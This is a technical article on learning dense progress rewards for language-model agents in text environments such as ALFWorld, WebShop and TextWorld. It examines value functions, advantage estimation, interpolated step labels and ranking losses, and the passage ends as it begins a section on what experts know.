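# Learning dense progress rewards for language-model agents from sparse success signals in text environments

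## Text environments that report only success, and what a progress reward adds

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many turns. It reads a description of its surroundings, writes a command, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends or it reaches its step limit. Researchers often train and test such agents in text environments, simulated worlds in which every observation and action is text. Most of these environments give a reward only at the end of an attempt. A progress reward model is a second model that scores the steps in between. It reads the attempt so far and outputs a number for how much of the task the agent has completed. Developers can add that number to the reward during training, or use it to choose among candidate actions while the agent works. The progress reward model is hard to train because the environment measures only the final outcome.

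### TextWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop

*TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) introduced a framework that generates text adventure games. The generator lays out rooms, places objects in them and creates a quest, such as opening a fridge, taking the apple and eating it. A generated game normally gives a positive reward only when the player reaches a winning state. The engine can also give an optional progress reward. It holds the complete state of the game, so it can update a winning sequence of commands as the player moves. The reward is positive when the last command shortened that sequence, negative when it lengthened it, and zero otherwise. A learned progress model is meant to approximate this kind of signal, but the engine computes it from internal records that an agent reading only text does not have.

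*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses the TextWorld engine to make text versions of household tasks from ALFRED, a benchmark for simulated robots. It has six types of task, with 3,553 training tasks and a test set of 134 tasks in rooms the agent has never visited. The agent sees only the effect of its last action and what is at its current location, and a failed command returns only the message that nothing happens. The reward is binary and comes at the end of the episode.

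One successful episode shows how little that is. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, print an expert's solution to the task "put a hot potato in diningtable", here with shortened observations and ALFWorld's own reward:

| Step | Action | What the agent sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 3 | a countertop with bread and a potato | 0 |
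| 2 | take potato 1 | the potato is in hand | 0 |
| 3 | go to microwave 1 | a closed microwave | 0 |
| 4 | heat potato 1 | the potato is hot | 0 |
| 5 | go to diningtable 1 | a table with a bowl on it | 0 |
| 6 | move potato 1 | the potato is on the table | 1 |

Beside it is a failed attempt at the same task, consisting of seven random moves that include visiting a stove burner and opening an empty drawer. Its rewards are all zero, so the two reward columns are identical through the first five steps. By then, an agent holding a hot potato in front of the dining table has received no more reward than one looking into an empty drawer.

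WebShop, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. The agent searches, clicks through results and options, and ends the episode by clicking "buy". Only then does it receive a reward, which can be fractional:

r = r_type × ( |U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price] ) / ( |U_att| + |U_opt| + 1 )

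U_att and U_opt are the attributes and options that the instruction asks for, Y_att and Y_opt are those of the purchased product, and the last term in the numerator is 1 if the price is within the limit. The factor r_type is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the product's title and category match the target's. It lowers the reward for buying the wrong kind of product, since butter and plant-based meat can share attributes such as "non-GMO" and even a pack size. One instruction asks for sneakers with two attributes (suited to rainy weather and puffy soles), one option (black and blue) and a price below 90 dollars. An agent that buys a waterproof black-and-blue pair with hard soles for 80 dollars meets three of the four conditions and earns 0.75 if the type matches fully.

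Shen and colleagues list WebShop's reward as "dense". It does give partial credit, but only at the purchase, and every earlier step earns nothing. Many training set-ups also drop the partial credit, counting r = 1 as success and anything less as failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, defines the reward for agent tasks in general as success or failure at the end. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VH-GPO*, let a teacher model rescue failed attempts and keep a rescue only if the environment verifies success, though they still report WebShop's partial-credit score next to the exact success rate. The best agent that Yao and colleagues trained averaged a partial-credit score of 62.4 out of 100 but fully satisfied only 28.7% of instructions, so a binary reward discards much of what WebShop measures.

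### Policies, values and advantages

All three environments are partially observable Markov decision processes, decision problems in which the true state of the world stays hidden and the agent sees only observations that depend on it. In ALFWorld the contents of closed drawers are hidden; in WebShop, the attributes that determine the reward. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, takes the usual way round this and treats the whole history of observations and actions as the state, s_t. An action a_t is one complete turn, including any reasoning the model writes before its command. (The tokens within a turn form a lower level of decisions, which matters later.)

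A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, and the return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there on,

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Three further quantities follow, in the form that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give them:

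- V^π(s), the value, is the expected return from state s when π chooses every action from there on.
- Q^π(s, a), the action value, is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards.
- A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the advantage, is how much better a is than what π would do on average.

With a reward of 1 for success, 0 otherwise and no discounting, V is the probability that this policy will finish the task from here. V depends on the policy as well as the state, so it differs between a clumsy agent and a skilled one in the same kitchen with the same potato.

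Using the text history as the state can also make it impossible to estimate an action's effect. Zhang gives a small example in which a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action and every recorded attempt succeeds. These records are equally consistent with the action helping or hurting, so no estimator that uses only histories, actions and outcomes can determine even the sign of its effect. This risk is greatest when the recorded actions come from an expert who could see what the text leaves out. An agent's own rollouts are safer because the agent chose its actions from the text alone.

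### Steps without a correct answer

An outcome reward model (ORM) reads a whole trajectory and predicts whether it satisfied the instruction. Developers train it on trajectories labeled with their final rewards. A process reward model (PRM) scores individual actions or intermediate states. PRMs come from work on mathematical reasoning, where each step is a line of working that a grader can often mark right or wrong on its own. Choudhury notes that the effect of writing a step is also known in advance in that setting, so a search procedure can lay out possible continuations before committing to any. An agent in a text environment usually has to take an action to learn its effect, for example opening a drawer to learn what is in it. Choudhury attributes this partly to randomness in the environment, but WebShop and TextWorld are deterministic by design, so the uncertainty there comes from what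 the agent cannot see.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), whose method *AgentPRM* shares its name with Choudhury's, argue that agent actions have no clear-cut correctness. Their example is a web agent that clicks the wrong button, lands on the wrong page and presses "back". The click was a poor choice, but it wasted only two steps. They also describe an agent that must log in before it can post a comment, and has to leave the comment page to do so. Measured by distance from the target page, this necessary step would count as moving backward.

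Their argument holds for most moves in these environments. But some moves can't be undone, and those can be plainly wrong. Clicking "buy" in WebShop ends the episode. In TextWorld an eaten apple is gone, and Côté and colleagues recall the trapdoor in the adventure game *Zork* that locks behind the player. Other moves can usefully be scored only by degree, which leaves open what the score should measure.

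### What a step's score can stand for

One candidate for a progress reward is the share of the task completed. That share depends on how it is measured, and ALFWorld already contains two measures. For evaluation, Shridhar and colleagues count goal conditions. "Put a hot potato on the countertop" has three (something is heated, a potato is on the countertop, a heated potato is on the countertop), so an agent that puts down a cold potato scores one third. Their rule-based expert splits a heating task into six subgoals, from finding the object to placing it. In the dining-table episode above, the goal conditions give 0 for three steps, one third once the potato is hot, and 1 at the end, while the subgoals give a score that rises evenly in sixths. Shen and colleagues get the same even rise by labelling step t of an expert's T steps with t/T.

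A score can also stand for the chance of eventual success, which is V or Q. Choudhury defines a PRM as an estimate of Q. This chance often rises with the share of the task completed, but not always. An agent that is holding a hot potato two rooms away from the table, with one step left in the episode, has done most of the task but cannot finish it. A very reliable agent has a chance of success near 1 before it has done anything.

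The remaining candidate is the advantage, which is the improvement due to the action. For that reliable agent, nearly every good action has an advantage close to zero because the policy would have taken it anyway, while the share completed still rises by a sixth each time. Xi and colleagues call the advantage "progress" and the chance of success "promise", whereas a progress reward model usually predicts the share completed. Two accurate scorers can therefore give the same step very different numbers because they measure different quantities.

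### Credit assignment and the vanishing-weight argument

Working out which actions deserve credit for a delayed reward is the credit assignment problem. The way text games are built makes it severe. Côté and colleagues put the typical rate at one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps, even under optimal play, and note that flipping a switch may have no visible effect and still be essential. Early neural agents first had to produce valid commands. Shridhar and colleagues initially tried reinforcement learning on ALFWorld with a reward for completing the goal, but gave up because their agent, which wrote commands token by token, almost never produced a valid one. They put the probability of generating a valid ten-token command at random at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Pretrained language models write valid commands from the start, so the remaining problem is to find out which commands mattered.

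Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same task and compares their final rewards. In its simplest multi-turn form, as *VETTA* (2026) describes it, every turn of an attempt receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful episode gets as much credit as a necessary step such as heating the potato. Li and colleagues stress that if all the attempts fail with the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the group provides no learning signal.

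Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is finer-grained in principle. It raises or lowers the probability of each action according to an estimate of that action's advantage, and a second network, the critic, learns V to make the estimate possible. The usual estimator is the one that Schulman and colleagues proposed, generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the change in estimated value over one step,

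δ_t = (reward for the step) + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

and adds up the present and later changes with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 1 the estimate is noisy, but errors in the critic do not bias it. Lower values reduce the noise but introduce bias from the critic's errors.

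Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, argue that this machinery fails when the only reward comes at the end, and they use the argument to motivate a model whose step scores add up to the final reward. Their derivation takes an episode that ends at index n, with the last decision at n − 1, and supposes that the critic has converged to the true expected return. Since only r_n can be non-zero, they write

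V(s_t) = γ^(n−t−1) E[r_n]

From this it follows that γV(s_(t+1)) equals V(s_t) at every intermediate step, so that δ_t = 0 for all of them. Only the last change survives, δ_(n−1) = r_n − E[r_n], and the estimator passes it back as

Â_t = (γλ)^(n−1−t) δ_(n−1)

The weight shrinks exponentially with distance from the end. For n = 20, the first action's weight is (γλ)^18, or about 0.33 with the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

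A weight of one third is not negligible, and ALFWorld episodes in the data of Wang and colleagues average only 8 turns, for which the same settings give the first action a weight of 0.69. With γ = λ = 1, the weight does not decay at all. The argument looks stronger if the decay runs over tokens, and Wang and colleagues do classify PPO's credit assignment as token-level. At fifty tokens per turn, eighteen turns make 900 tokens, and the weight falls to about 10⁻²⁴.

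The more serious trouble is in the first line of the derivation. E[r_n] is a single number, the average outcome, and it is the same at every step. A converged critic does not predict the average outcome. It predicts the outcome given the present state, and that prediction moves as the agent gets closer to finishing or gets lost. Write p_t for the probability of success given s_t. Then V(s_t) = γ^(n−t−1) p_t, and for every step before the last

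δ_t = γ^(n−t−1) (p_(t+1) − p_t)

which is zero only when the step left the chance of success unchanged. Take invented but plausible numbers for the potato episode, without discounting. The agent starts with a 0.50 chance of success. The chance rises to 0.70 when it finds the potato, then to 0.72 with the potato in hand, 0.75 at the microwave, 0.90 once the potato is hot, 0.95 at the table and 1 at the end. The changes are 0.20, 0.02, 0.03, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. That is a reward for every step, and the largest amounts go to the two steps that settled the most.

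The shrinking weights also do less harm than the derivation implies. The estimator gives an action's own δ a weight of 1 wherever the action falls in the episode, and λ reduces only the contribution of later changes, many of which are due to later actions. Schulman and colleagues prove that with the correct V, the one-step change δ_t is already an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in some score of the state to the ordinary reward. They also show that when this score is V, the shaped reward is exactly δ_t, so a good critic is also a dense reward model.

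The derivation describes a critic that has learned only the average success rate. This is realistic early in training, or when the critic has few successes to learn from, and in those cases the decay is real. The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. On ALFWorld's unseen tasks, PPO raised the success rate of an agent already trained on expert trajectories from 73.1% to 73.9%, which is one more task out of 134. But their reinforcement-learning phase lasted only one epoch, so the small gain could also be due to the short run rather than a weak critic.

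On this view, the obstacle is learning an informative value function from sparse outcomes, and a separate progress model is one of several ways to address it. *TPPO* (2026) keeps the critic and tries to train it better, on reasoning tasks and without extra supervision. *GAGPO* (2026) removes the critic network and computes value estimates for ALFWorld and WebShop directly from groups of rollouts, then uses them to propagate the outcome back to individual steps. A progress model has the advantage that developers can train it before the policy's first update, and on data not used to train an ordinary critic, such as expert trajectories. Zhang's caution applies to both critics and PRMs. Their scores are predictions, and they become evidence of what an action contributed only after someone has checked them against real continuations from the same state.

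## Interpolating progress labels along expert trajectories

Once an expert trajectory has ended in success, counting its steps is enough to label them. If the expert took T actions, linear interpolation gives the state after action t the label

r_t = t/T

so the first action of a six-step solution earns 1/6 and the last earns 1. Nobody has to judge an individual step, and the environment has to supply only its final confirmation of success. Rewritten as 1 − (T − t)/T, the label is one minus the fraction of the expert's actions that still lie ahead.

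The rule measures the share of the task completed, in units of the expert's own steps, and not the chance of success.

### Origins in robot and video learning

The rule comes from robotics, where a video of someone doing a task is often easier to get than a reward function for it. Shen and colleagues cite two robotics papers when they introduce it, but only *VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025) contains the formula. *VITA* trains a model to predict progress between 0 and 1 from a robot's camera images and a written instruction. The target for frame t of an expert video is t/T, which assumes that progress increases steadily in expert demonstrations. Ziakas and Russo train the model on 2,986 demonstrations of a robot arm picking objects up and putting them down. They call the result a value function, a looser use of the term than the expected return V.

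The other paper, by Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, makes the same assumption but uses only the order of the frames. Their model gives each frame i a score u_i, and takes the probability that frame i comes later than frame j to be

P(i after j) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into ratings. Training raises the probability of the true order for pairs of frames from the same video. The scores have no natural zero, so Yang and colleagues fix the first frame's score at 0 and pass the scores through the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The output is the probability that a frame lies further along than the start, which is 0.5 at the start and rises towards 1.

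Lee, Szot and colleagues used this idea before either paper, in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (2021). They trained a model to predict "goal proximity", an estimate of how many actions remain before the goal. The last frame of every demonstration is labeled 1.0, and earlier frames get lower labels. In their illustration, a five-frame demonstration starts at 0.6 and a three-frame one at 0.8. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), which builds on this method, describes the decrease as exponential.

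Linear and exponentially decayed labels differ when experts need different numbers of steps. The linear label t/T for a state two actions before the goal is 0.67 in a six-step trajectory and 0.90 in a twenty-step one. If labels instead decay exponentially by a factor of 0.9 per action, that state gets 0.81 in both. Exponentially decayed labels also equal, up to a constant factor, the discounted value of a success reward under the expert's policy, so they are a value function V in the strict sense, though not for the agent's policy.

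*TimeRewarder* (2025) uses a model that estimates how far apart in time two frames of an expert video are, without needing a record of the actions taken between them.

### Examples of no progress

When a model trains only on expert trajectories, its progress labels always rise, and it can fit them fairly well by counting steps. To guard against this, *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) marks the position of only the first frame in its video model, because a model with a position marker on every frame could infer progress from the markers and ignore the images. A model also needs examples in which time passes but progress does not rise, and researchers have found several ways to make them.

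Zhang and colleagues make theirs from the demonstrations themselves. They pair a video with the instruction for a different task and set the target to zero throughout, so that the model has to read the instruction. With z for the instruction and o for the frames, the basic loss is

L = Σ_t ( R(o_1…o_t, z) − t/T )² + Σ_t R(o′_1…o′_t, z)²

where o′ is the video that does not match. They also rewind clips. They cut a video at a random frame i, play the last few frames backwards, and give the t-th rewound frame the label (i − t)/T. A six-frame video cut at frame 4 and rewound by two frames then has the labels 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6. If the cut falls just as a robot grasps a cup, the clip looks like a robot that grasped the cup and dropped it. Some rewound clips are physically impossible, but Zhang and colleagues expect no harm from them because the robot will never produce such a sequence.

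Rewinding does not carry over directly from video to text. A video of a hand closing on a cup looks like a release when played backwards, but a reversed ALFWorld log shows the agent heating a potato before picking it up, which describes neither cooling the potato nor putting it back. To get decreasing progress labels in a text environment, a developer would have to take actions that undo the progress and record the resulting observations.

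Low labels can also come from the agent's attempts. Lee and colleagues keep updating their model on these attempts, with targets that *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* describes as near zero. This corrects the model in states where the policy might otherwise exploit it. But the same paper points out that every state the agent explores gets a low label, even one on a shorter route to the goal than the expert's. Yang and colleagues leave their ranking model unchanged and train a separate classifier to tell expert frames from the agent's. They then multiply the progress score by a factor that shrinks when a frame looks unlike the expert's.

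In text environments, issuing commands at random is an easier way to collect failures. Resets take almost no time or compute and no robot can break, so random commands can produce as many failures as needed.

### How Shen and colleagues built RewardPrediction

RewardPrediction is a benchmark for step scores. At each step, a model receives the goal and the observations and actions so far, and must output the label. The benchmark has 2,454 trajectories from ALFWorld, TextWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school science experiments) and BlocksWorld (a planning puzzle in which the agent restacks coloured blocks). Each successful trajectory is paired with a failed one that has the same goal.

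To make a successful trajectory, Shen and colleagues take an expert's solution and add zero to three random steps, split at random between the beginning and the end. The expert's t-th step is labeled t/T, where T is the number of expert steps. The random steps keep the environment's reward, which is normally 0 before the expert starts and can be 1 after the goal is reached. In the latter case, the label stays at its maximum while the agent acts at random. Adding random steps weakens the link between a step's position and its label, since the expert's first action can be anywhere from first to fourth in the trajectory. Where success ends the episode, as a purchase does in WebShop, random steps can presumably be added only at the start.

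A random policy acting on the same task generates the failed trajectory in each pair. Shen and colleagues discard any random trajectory that overlaps an expert demonstration or matches part of one, to avoid labeling an accidentally useful sequence as a failure. This filter also removes failures that began well. They leave the environment's observations and available commands unchanged.

The hot-potato task from ALFWorld, whose native rewards were zero until the last expert action, now looks like this:

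| Step | Expert trajectory | Label | Random trajectory | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 3 | 0.17 | go to stoveburner 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | take potato 1 | 0.33 | go to cabinet 7 | 0.00 |
| 3 | go to microwave 1 | 0.50 | go to drawer 6 | 0.00 |
| 4 | heat potato 1 | 0.67 | open drawer 6 | 0.00 |
| 5 | go to diningtable 1 | 0.83 | go to cabinet 8 | 0.00 |
| 6 | move potato 1 | 1.00 | open cabinet 8 | 0.00 |
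| 7 | go to toaster 1 (random step) | 1.00 | go to toaster 1 | 0.00 |

Both trajectories end with the same command and the same observation of an empty toaster, but the final step is labeled 1.00 in one and 0.00 in the other. A model given only the latest action and observation could not predict both labels correctly. It also needs the history, in which one agent has put a hot potato on the table.

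A TextWorld example appears to have padding at the start of the trajectory. The agent first examines a box unrelated to the quest, and this action is labeled 0. The labels for the next five actions, from picking up a keycard to putting a knife on a board, rise from 0.20 to 1.00 in steps of 0.20.

Shen and colleagues describe the labels of failed trajectories as r_t = 0 in their main text, but in their appendix they say only that r_t ≠ 1 at every step. The two descriptions are equivalent in ALFWorld, TextWorld and BlocksWorld, where the native reward is either 0 or 1, but not in environments that give partial credit. Their ScienceWorld example fits only the appendix description, because a random agent earns 0.08 for opening a door and keeps that label to the end. The expert also earned 0.08 for opening a door on the same task, so the failed trajectory passed the filter despite sharing a useful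 step with the demonstration. The filter may have missed the overlap because the commands differ slightly ("open door" and "open door to outside").

The labels on the successful ScienceWorld trajectory do not follow t/T either. The task is to find a living thing and move it to a yellow box. The label jumps from 0.17 to 0.67 when the agent focuses on a baby wolf, then stays at 0.75 for six steps while the agent mostly opens doors and walks through the house. These numbers look like ScienceWorld's own score, which runs from 0 to 100, divided by 100. If the other ScienceWorld trajectories are labeled the same way, the benchmark measures progress by an expert's step count in four environments and by a designer's scoring scheme in the fifth.

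The expert data come from different places:

| Environment | Source of the successful trajectories | Successful / failed |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | training tasks with expert solutions, 56 for each of the six task types | 336 / 336 |
| ScienceWorld | test tasks solved by the environment's built-in expert | 191 / 191 |
| WebShop | human shoppers, sampled from 711 successful sessions | 300 / 300 |
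| BlocksWorld | half of the 500 official puzzles, with a translator that puts the states into English | 250 / 250 |
| TextWorld | newly generated cooking and treasure-hunting games | 150 / 150 |

The main text describes all 672 ALFWorld trajectories as expert ones, but according to the appendix, half are random. In ScienceWorld, Shen and colleagues left out tasks, such as growing fruit, in which the built-in expert could not reliably reach the full score. They also changed the penalty for a fatal mistake from −100 to 0. WebShop is the only environment where the experts are people, so T there counts all of a person's clicks, whatever their purpose.

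### Fitting a model to the numbers

The direct way to use these labels is regression. The model reads the history h_t and outputs a number, and training minimises the squared difference from t/T. Ziakas and Russo do this, as do Zhang and colleagues, who argue that fixed targets make training more stable than relative ones and yield a reward between 0 and 1 without further conversion. A developer can instead treat the label y as a probability and minimise the cross-entropy

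−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where p is the model's output. The two losses punish large errors differently. If the task is finished (y = 1) and the model outputs 0.01, the squared error is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the cross-entropy is 4.6 and has no upper limit.

With enough data, the best prediction under both losses is the average label among all trajectories that share the history. These labels can differ because they depend on T, which is not yet known. Suppose that after three actions, half the matching expert trajectories need three more and the other half need seven more. Their labels are 0.5 and 0.3, so the best prediction is 0.4. In an expert trajectory without padding, t is known from the history, so the model only has to estimate 1/T, which largely amounts to forecasting how long the expert will take.

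### The ranking loss in RewardPrediction's supervised models

Shen and colleagues do not regress on their labels. They build pairs in which one sample has a higher reward than the other, and train the model to score the better one higher:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( r_θ(y_w) − r_θ(y_l) ) ]

Here y_w is the preferred trajectory, y_l is the rejected one, r_θ is the model's score and E is the average over pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred trajectory scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. It has the same form as the loss of Yang and colleagues, because σ(u_i − u_j) equals their Bradley–Terry fraction. Developers also use this loss to train reward models on human preferences between chatbot answers.

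The base model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model, with an added output layer that produces a single number. Shen and colleagues train it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns small matrices that modify them. The matrices have rank 16 and apply to every linear layer. The input, up to 8,192 tokens long, is the goal followed by the actions and observations in order, with tags around each. The model processes this history from scratch at every step, without using its previous score.

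Five of the six models each train on 35,000 pairs from one environment, and the sixth trains on all 175,000 pairs. All use a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and train for three epochs, except the WebShop and combined models, which train for two. Training takes about four hours on two GPUs for ALFWorld and about twenty hours on four GPUs for the combined model. The single-environment models track the benchmark's labels far better in the environment they trained on than in most others.

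The number of pairs is a poor measure of how much expert behaviour the models have seen. For ALFWorld, the 35,000 pairs amount to roughly ten per training task. If the WebShop pairs come from the benchmark's pool of 711 human sessions, each session appears in about fifty pairs. Much of the variety must then come from different cut-off points, paddings and random partners.

Shen and colleagues took the idea from a critic that Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, trained to score plans written in words. That critic learned from pairs without any interpolated numbers. Starting from part of a plan, Chen and colleagues appended either its real next steps or steps from an unrelated task, and they also shuffled the order of steps. The critic outputs a cost C, which should be lower for the better plan of each pair, and the loss is

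L = max(0, 1 + C_better − C_worse)² + 0.01 (C_better² + C_worse²)

The published formula has a minus sign before the first term, which must be a mistake, since minimising it would make the ordering worse. The first term is zero once the better plan leads by 1. The second is a centering term that keeps all costs near zero. Shen and colleagues mention such a term in their main text, but the loss in their appendix omits it.

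### What ranking keeps of the interpolated scale

Ranking uses only the order of the labels, not their spacing. If the model's scores are the same, a pair labeled 0.17 and 0.33 contributes the same loss as a pair labeled 0.17 and 1.00. Replacing every t/T with its square would produce the same pairs, and therefore the same model. When a pair compares an expert trajectory with its random partner, any positive label for the expert has the same effect. The even spacing of t/T affects the training data only when a pair combines steps from expert trajectories of different lengths, where, for example, step 3 of 6 outranks step 4 of 10.

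The gaps between the model's scores therefore do not measure progress. If one situation outranks another in 80% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If it outranks the other every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap can grow until training ends or some other constraint stops it. Picking up the potato always comes before heating it in successful episodes, so a model trained on such pairs can score the two far apart even though their labels differ by only 0.33. The margin that Chen and colleagues use limits this stretching but does not restore the scale of the labels. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring steps, a six-step solution spans 5 units from first step to last and a twelve-step solution spans 11, whereas t/T always stays between 0 and 1.

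Training excludes pairs of steps with equal labels. The random trajectory in the potato example has seven labels of 0.00, so no two of its steps can form a pair. The loss therefore doesn't directly penalise a score that drifts while the agent opens one cabinet after another, or when it wanders to the toaster after success, where both labels are 1.00. Regression would penalise the drift in both cases.

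The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. If both trajectories in every pair have the same goal, the added constant can differ between goals. A raw score of 2 might then mean a finished task for one goal and a poor start for another. A centering term reduces this drift, but it does not determine which score means "finished".

How much these losses matter depends on the use. An agent that scores three candidate actions for the same goal and picks the best needs only the order of the scores. A developer who adds the change in score to the reward also needs the gaps between scores to be sensible, and one who wants to stop the agent when the task is done needs a fixed top of the scale. Shen and colleagues compute the benchmark's metric, the EPIC distance, from the correlation between scores and labels within each trajectory, so uneven spacing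 affects it but shifting or uniformly stretching the scores does not. They therefore grade their supervised models partly on the spacing of the labels, which the ranking loss does not directly train them to match.

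## What interpolation assumes and where it fails

Linear interpolation starts from two facts about a trajectory, that it succeeded and how long it was, and produces a number for every step. Everything else in the labels comes from assumptions:

- Every step of the expert contributes the same amount.
- Progress never falls.
- The expert wastes no steps.
- The label depends on the agent's situation, and not on how long the agent took to reach it.
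- Failed attempts contain no progress.
- Random failures resemble the failures of a real agent.

The last two assumptions concern the zero labels that Shen and colleagues add for failed attempts, since t/T applies only to successful ones. All six assumptions can fail in a text environment, though some do much more damage than others when they fail.

### Unequal steps, wasted steps and setbacks

*PROGRM* (2025), which trains a progress model for agents that operate phone apps, rejects plain interpolation because some steps in a successful attempt are "hollow". In a hollow step, the agent explores or does something useless, and the task gets no closer to completion. Interpolation still credits each of these steps with 1/T of the progress.

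Steps also differ in how much the choice of action matters, but the interpolated label rises by the same amount at each one. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) replayed successful trajectories from ALFWorld's hand-coded expert and identified which available commands would have been acceptable at each step. When the expert took, cleaned or put down the object, a random command was acceptable about 4% of the time. When it was still looking for the object, a random command was acceptable between 48% and 74% of the time, because any unchecked cabinet or drawer would do.

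The expert also wastes steps. Yang, Tang and colleagues had to set aside those in which it looked around, closed a receptacle or discarded a wrong object. Each of these steps increases T, which lowers the share of every useful step in the trajectory.

Setbacks are a different problem, because competent experts rarely have them. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) describes an agent that has to heat a mug but puts the wrong object in the microwave. The agent must remove that object before continuing, so it needs more actions to finish than it did before the mistake. A good progress score would drop at this point, but expert trajectories contain no such drop to learn from.

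### The same potato with two labels

The dependence on elapsed time causes the most trouble, as an invented example from the hot-potato task shows. One expert goes straight to the right countertop, picks up the potato at step 2 and finishes at step 6. Another first spends eight steps going to four cabinets and opening each one, then follows the same route, picking up the potato at step 10 and finishing at step 14.

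From the moment each expert sets off for the countertop, the two have exactly the same work left:

| Situation | Actions left | t/T, direct expert | t/T, searching expert | 0.95^(actions left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about to go to the countertop | 6 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| at the countertop | 5 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| potato in hand | 4 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| at the microwave | 3 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
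| potato hot | 2 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| at the dining table | 1 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| potato on the table | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is the discounted value of a guaranteed success, with a discount factor of 0.95 per action. Like the exponentially decayed labels from robotics, it depends only on the number of actions remaining, so it is the same for both experts.

When the agent is holding the potato, squared-error regression on the current situation alone would predict the average of 0.33 and 0.71. If both experts are equally common, that average is about 0.52, which is off by 0.19 for each expert.

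A model that reads the full history can do better, at least on the training data. One history contains four empty cabinets and the other contains none, so nothing prevents the model from outputting 0.33 for one and 0.71 for the other. But the only difference between the two labels is the time spent. If n is the number of actions left, the label is

t / (t + n)

and n is 4 in both cases. To fit both labels, the model has to use t, or something that stands in for it, such as the number of cabinets opened or the length of the log. The better it fits, the more its score for a given amount of remaining work rises with the time already spent.

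Interpolation can give a higher label to the situation that is further from success. The searching expert has a label of 0.71 when holding a cold potato, while the direct expert has 0.67 when holding a hot one. After searching four empty cabinets but before finding the potato, the searching expert has a label of 0.57, which is higher than the direct expert's 0.50 when it is at the microwave with the potato.

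The random padding that Shen and colleagues use is too short to hide eight steps of searching, and it also creates conflicting labels if the expert searches. Opening an empty drawer is labeled 0 when it is random padding but gets a positive label when it is part of the expert's search, and early in an episode the two can look exactly alike.

### What t/T has in common with a value

The label t/T lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability of success. An expert that always succeeds has a success probability of 1 at every step, while its label rises from 0 to 1. A developer who assumed that attempts scoring below 0.5 would probably fail, and stopped them, would stop all of this expert's attempts at the start.

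Interpolation more closely resembles the discounted value. When the number of remaining actions n is small, γ^n is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)n, so it falls by about 1 − γ for each additional remaining action. The label t/T equals 1 − n/T, so it falls by 1/T instead. The two rates match at γ = 0.95 when the expert takes twenty steps, at about 0.83 for the direct expert, and at about 0.93 for the searching expert. Interpolation therefore behaves somewhat like a value function whose discount varies with the number of steps the expert happened to take in each trajectory.

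This also makes it possible to say when the labels put situations in the right order. Within one trajectory, fewer actions left always means a higher label. For two situations from different trajectories, with n₁ smaller than n₂, the label of the nearer one is higher only if

n₁ / n₂ < T₁ / T₂

This condition always holds when the lengths are equal. It fails in the reversed pair above, where n₁/n₂ is 2/4, or 0.5, and T₁/T₂ is 6/14, or about 0.43. The expert's route must also be near the shortest, so that the number of actions the expert went on to take is close to the number the task needed from that point. Many BlocksWorld puzzles of the same size probably come close to meeting both conditions, while ALFWorld tasks that involve a search often do not.

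Unequal lengths matter less when an agent compares candidate actions from the same history, because t is the same for all of them and t/(t + n) is highest for the one with the smallest n. A model whose scores are badly distorted across episodes can therefore still pick the right command within one. The distortion matters again when a developer compares partial attempts of different lengths, or rewards the agent for the rise in score from one step to the next.

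### Experts that know where the potato is

The two experts in the example differed in what they knew. The direct expert might have been lucky, or it might have had information that the agent lacks. Which of these is true affects every label on a search step, so it matters what information ALFWorld's expert can access.

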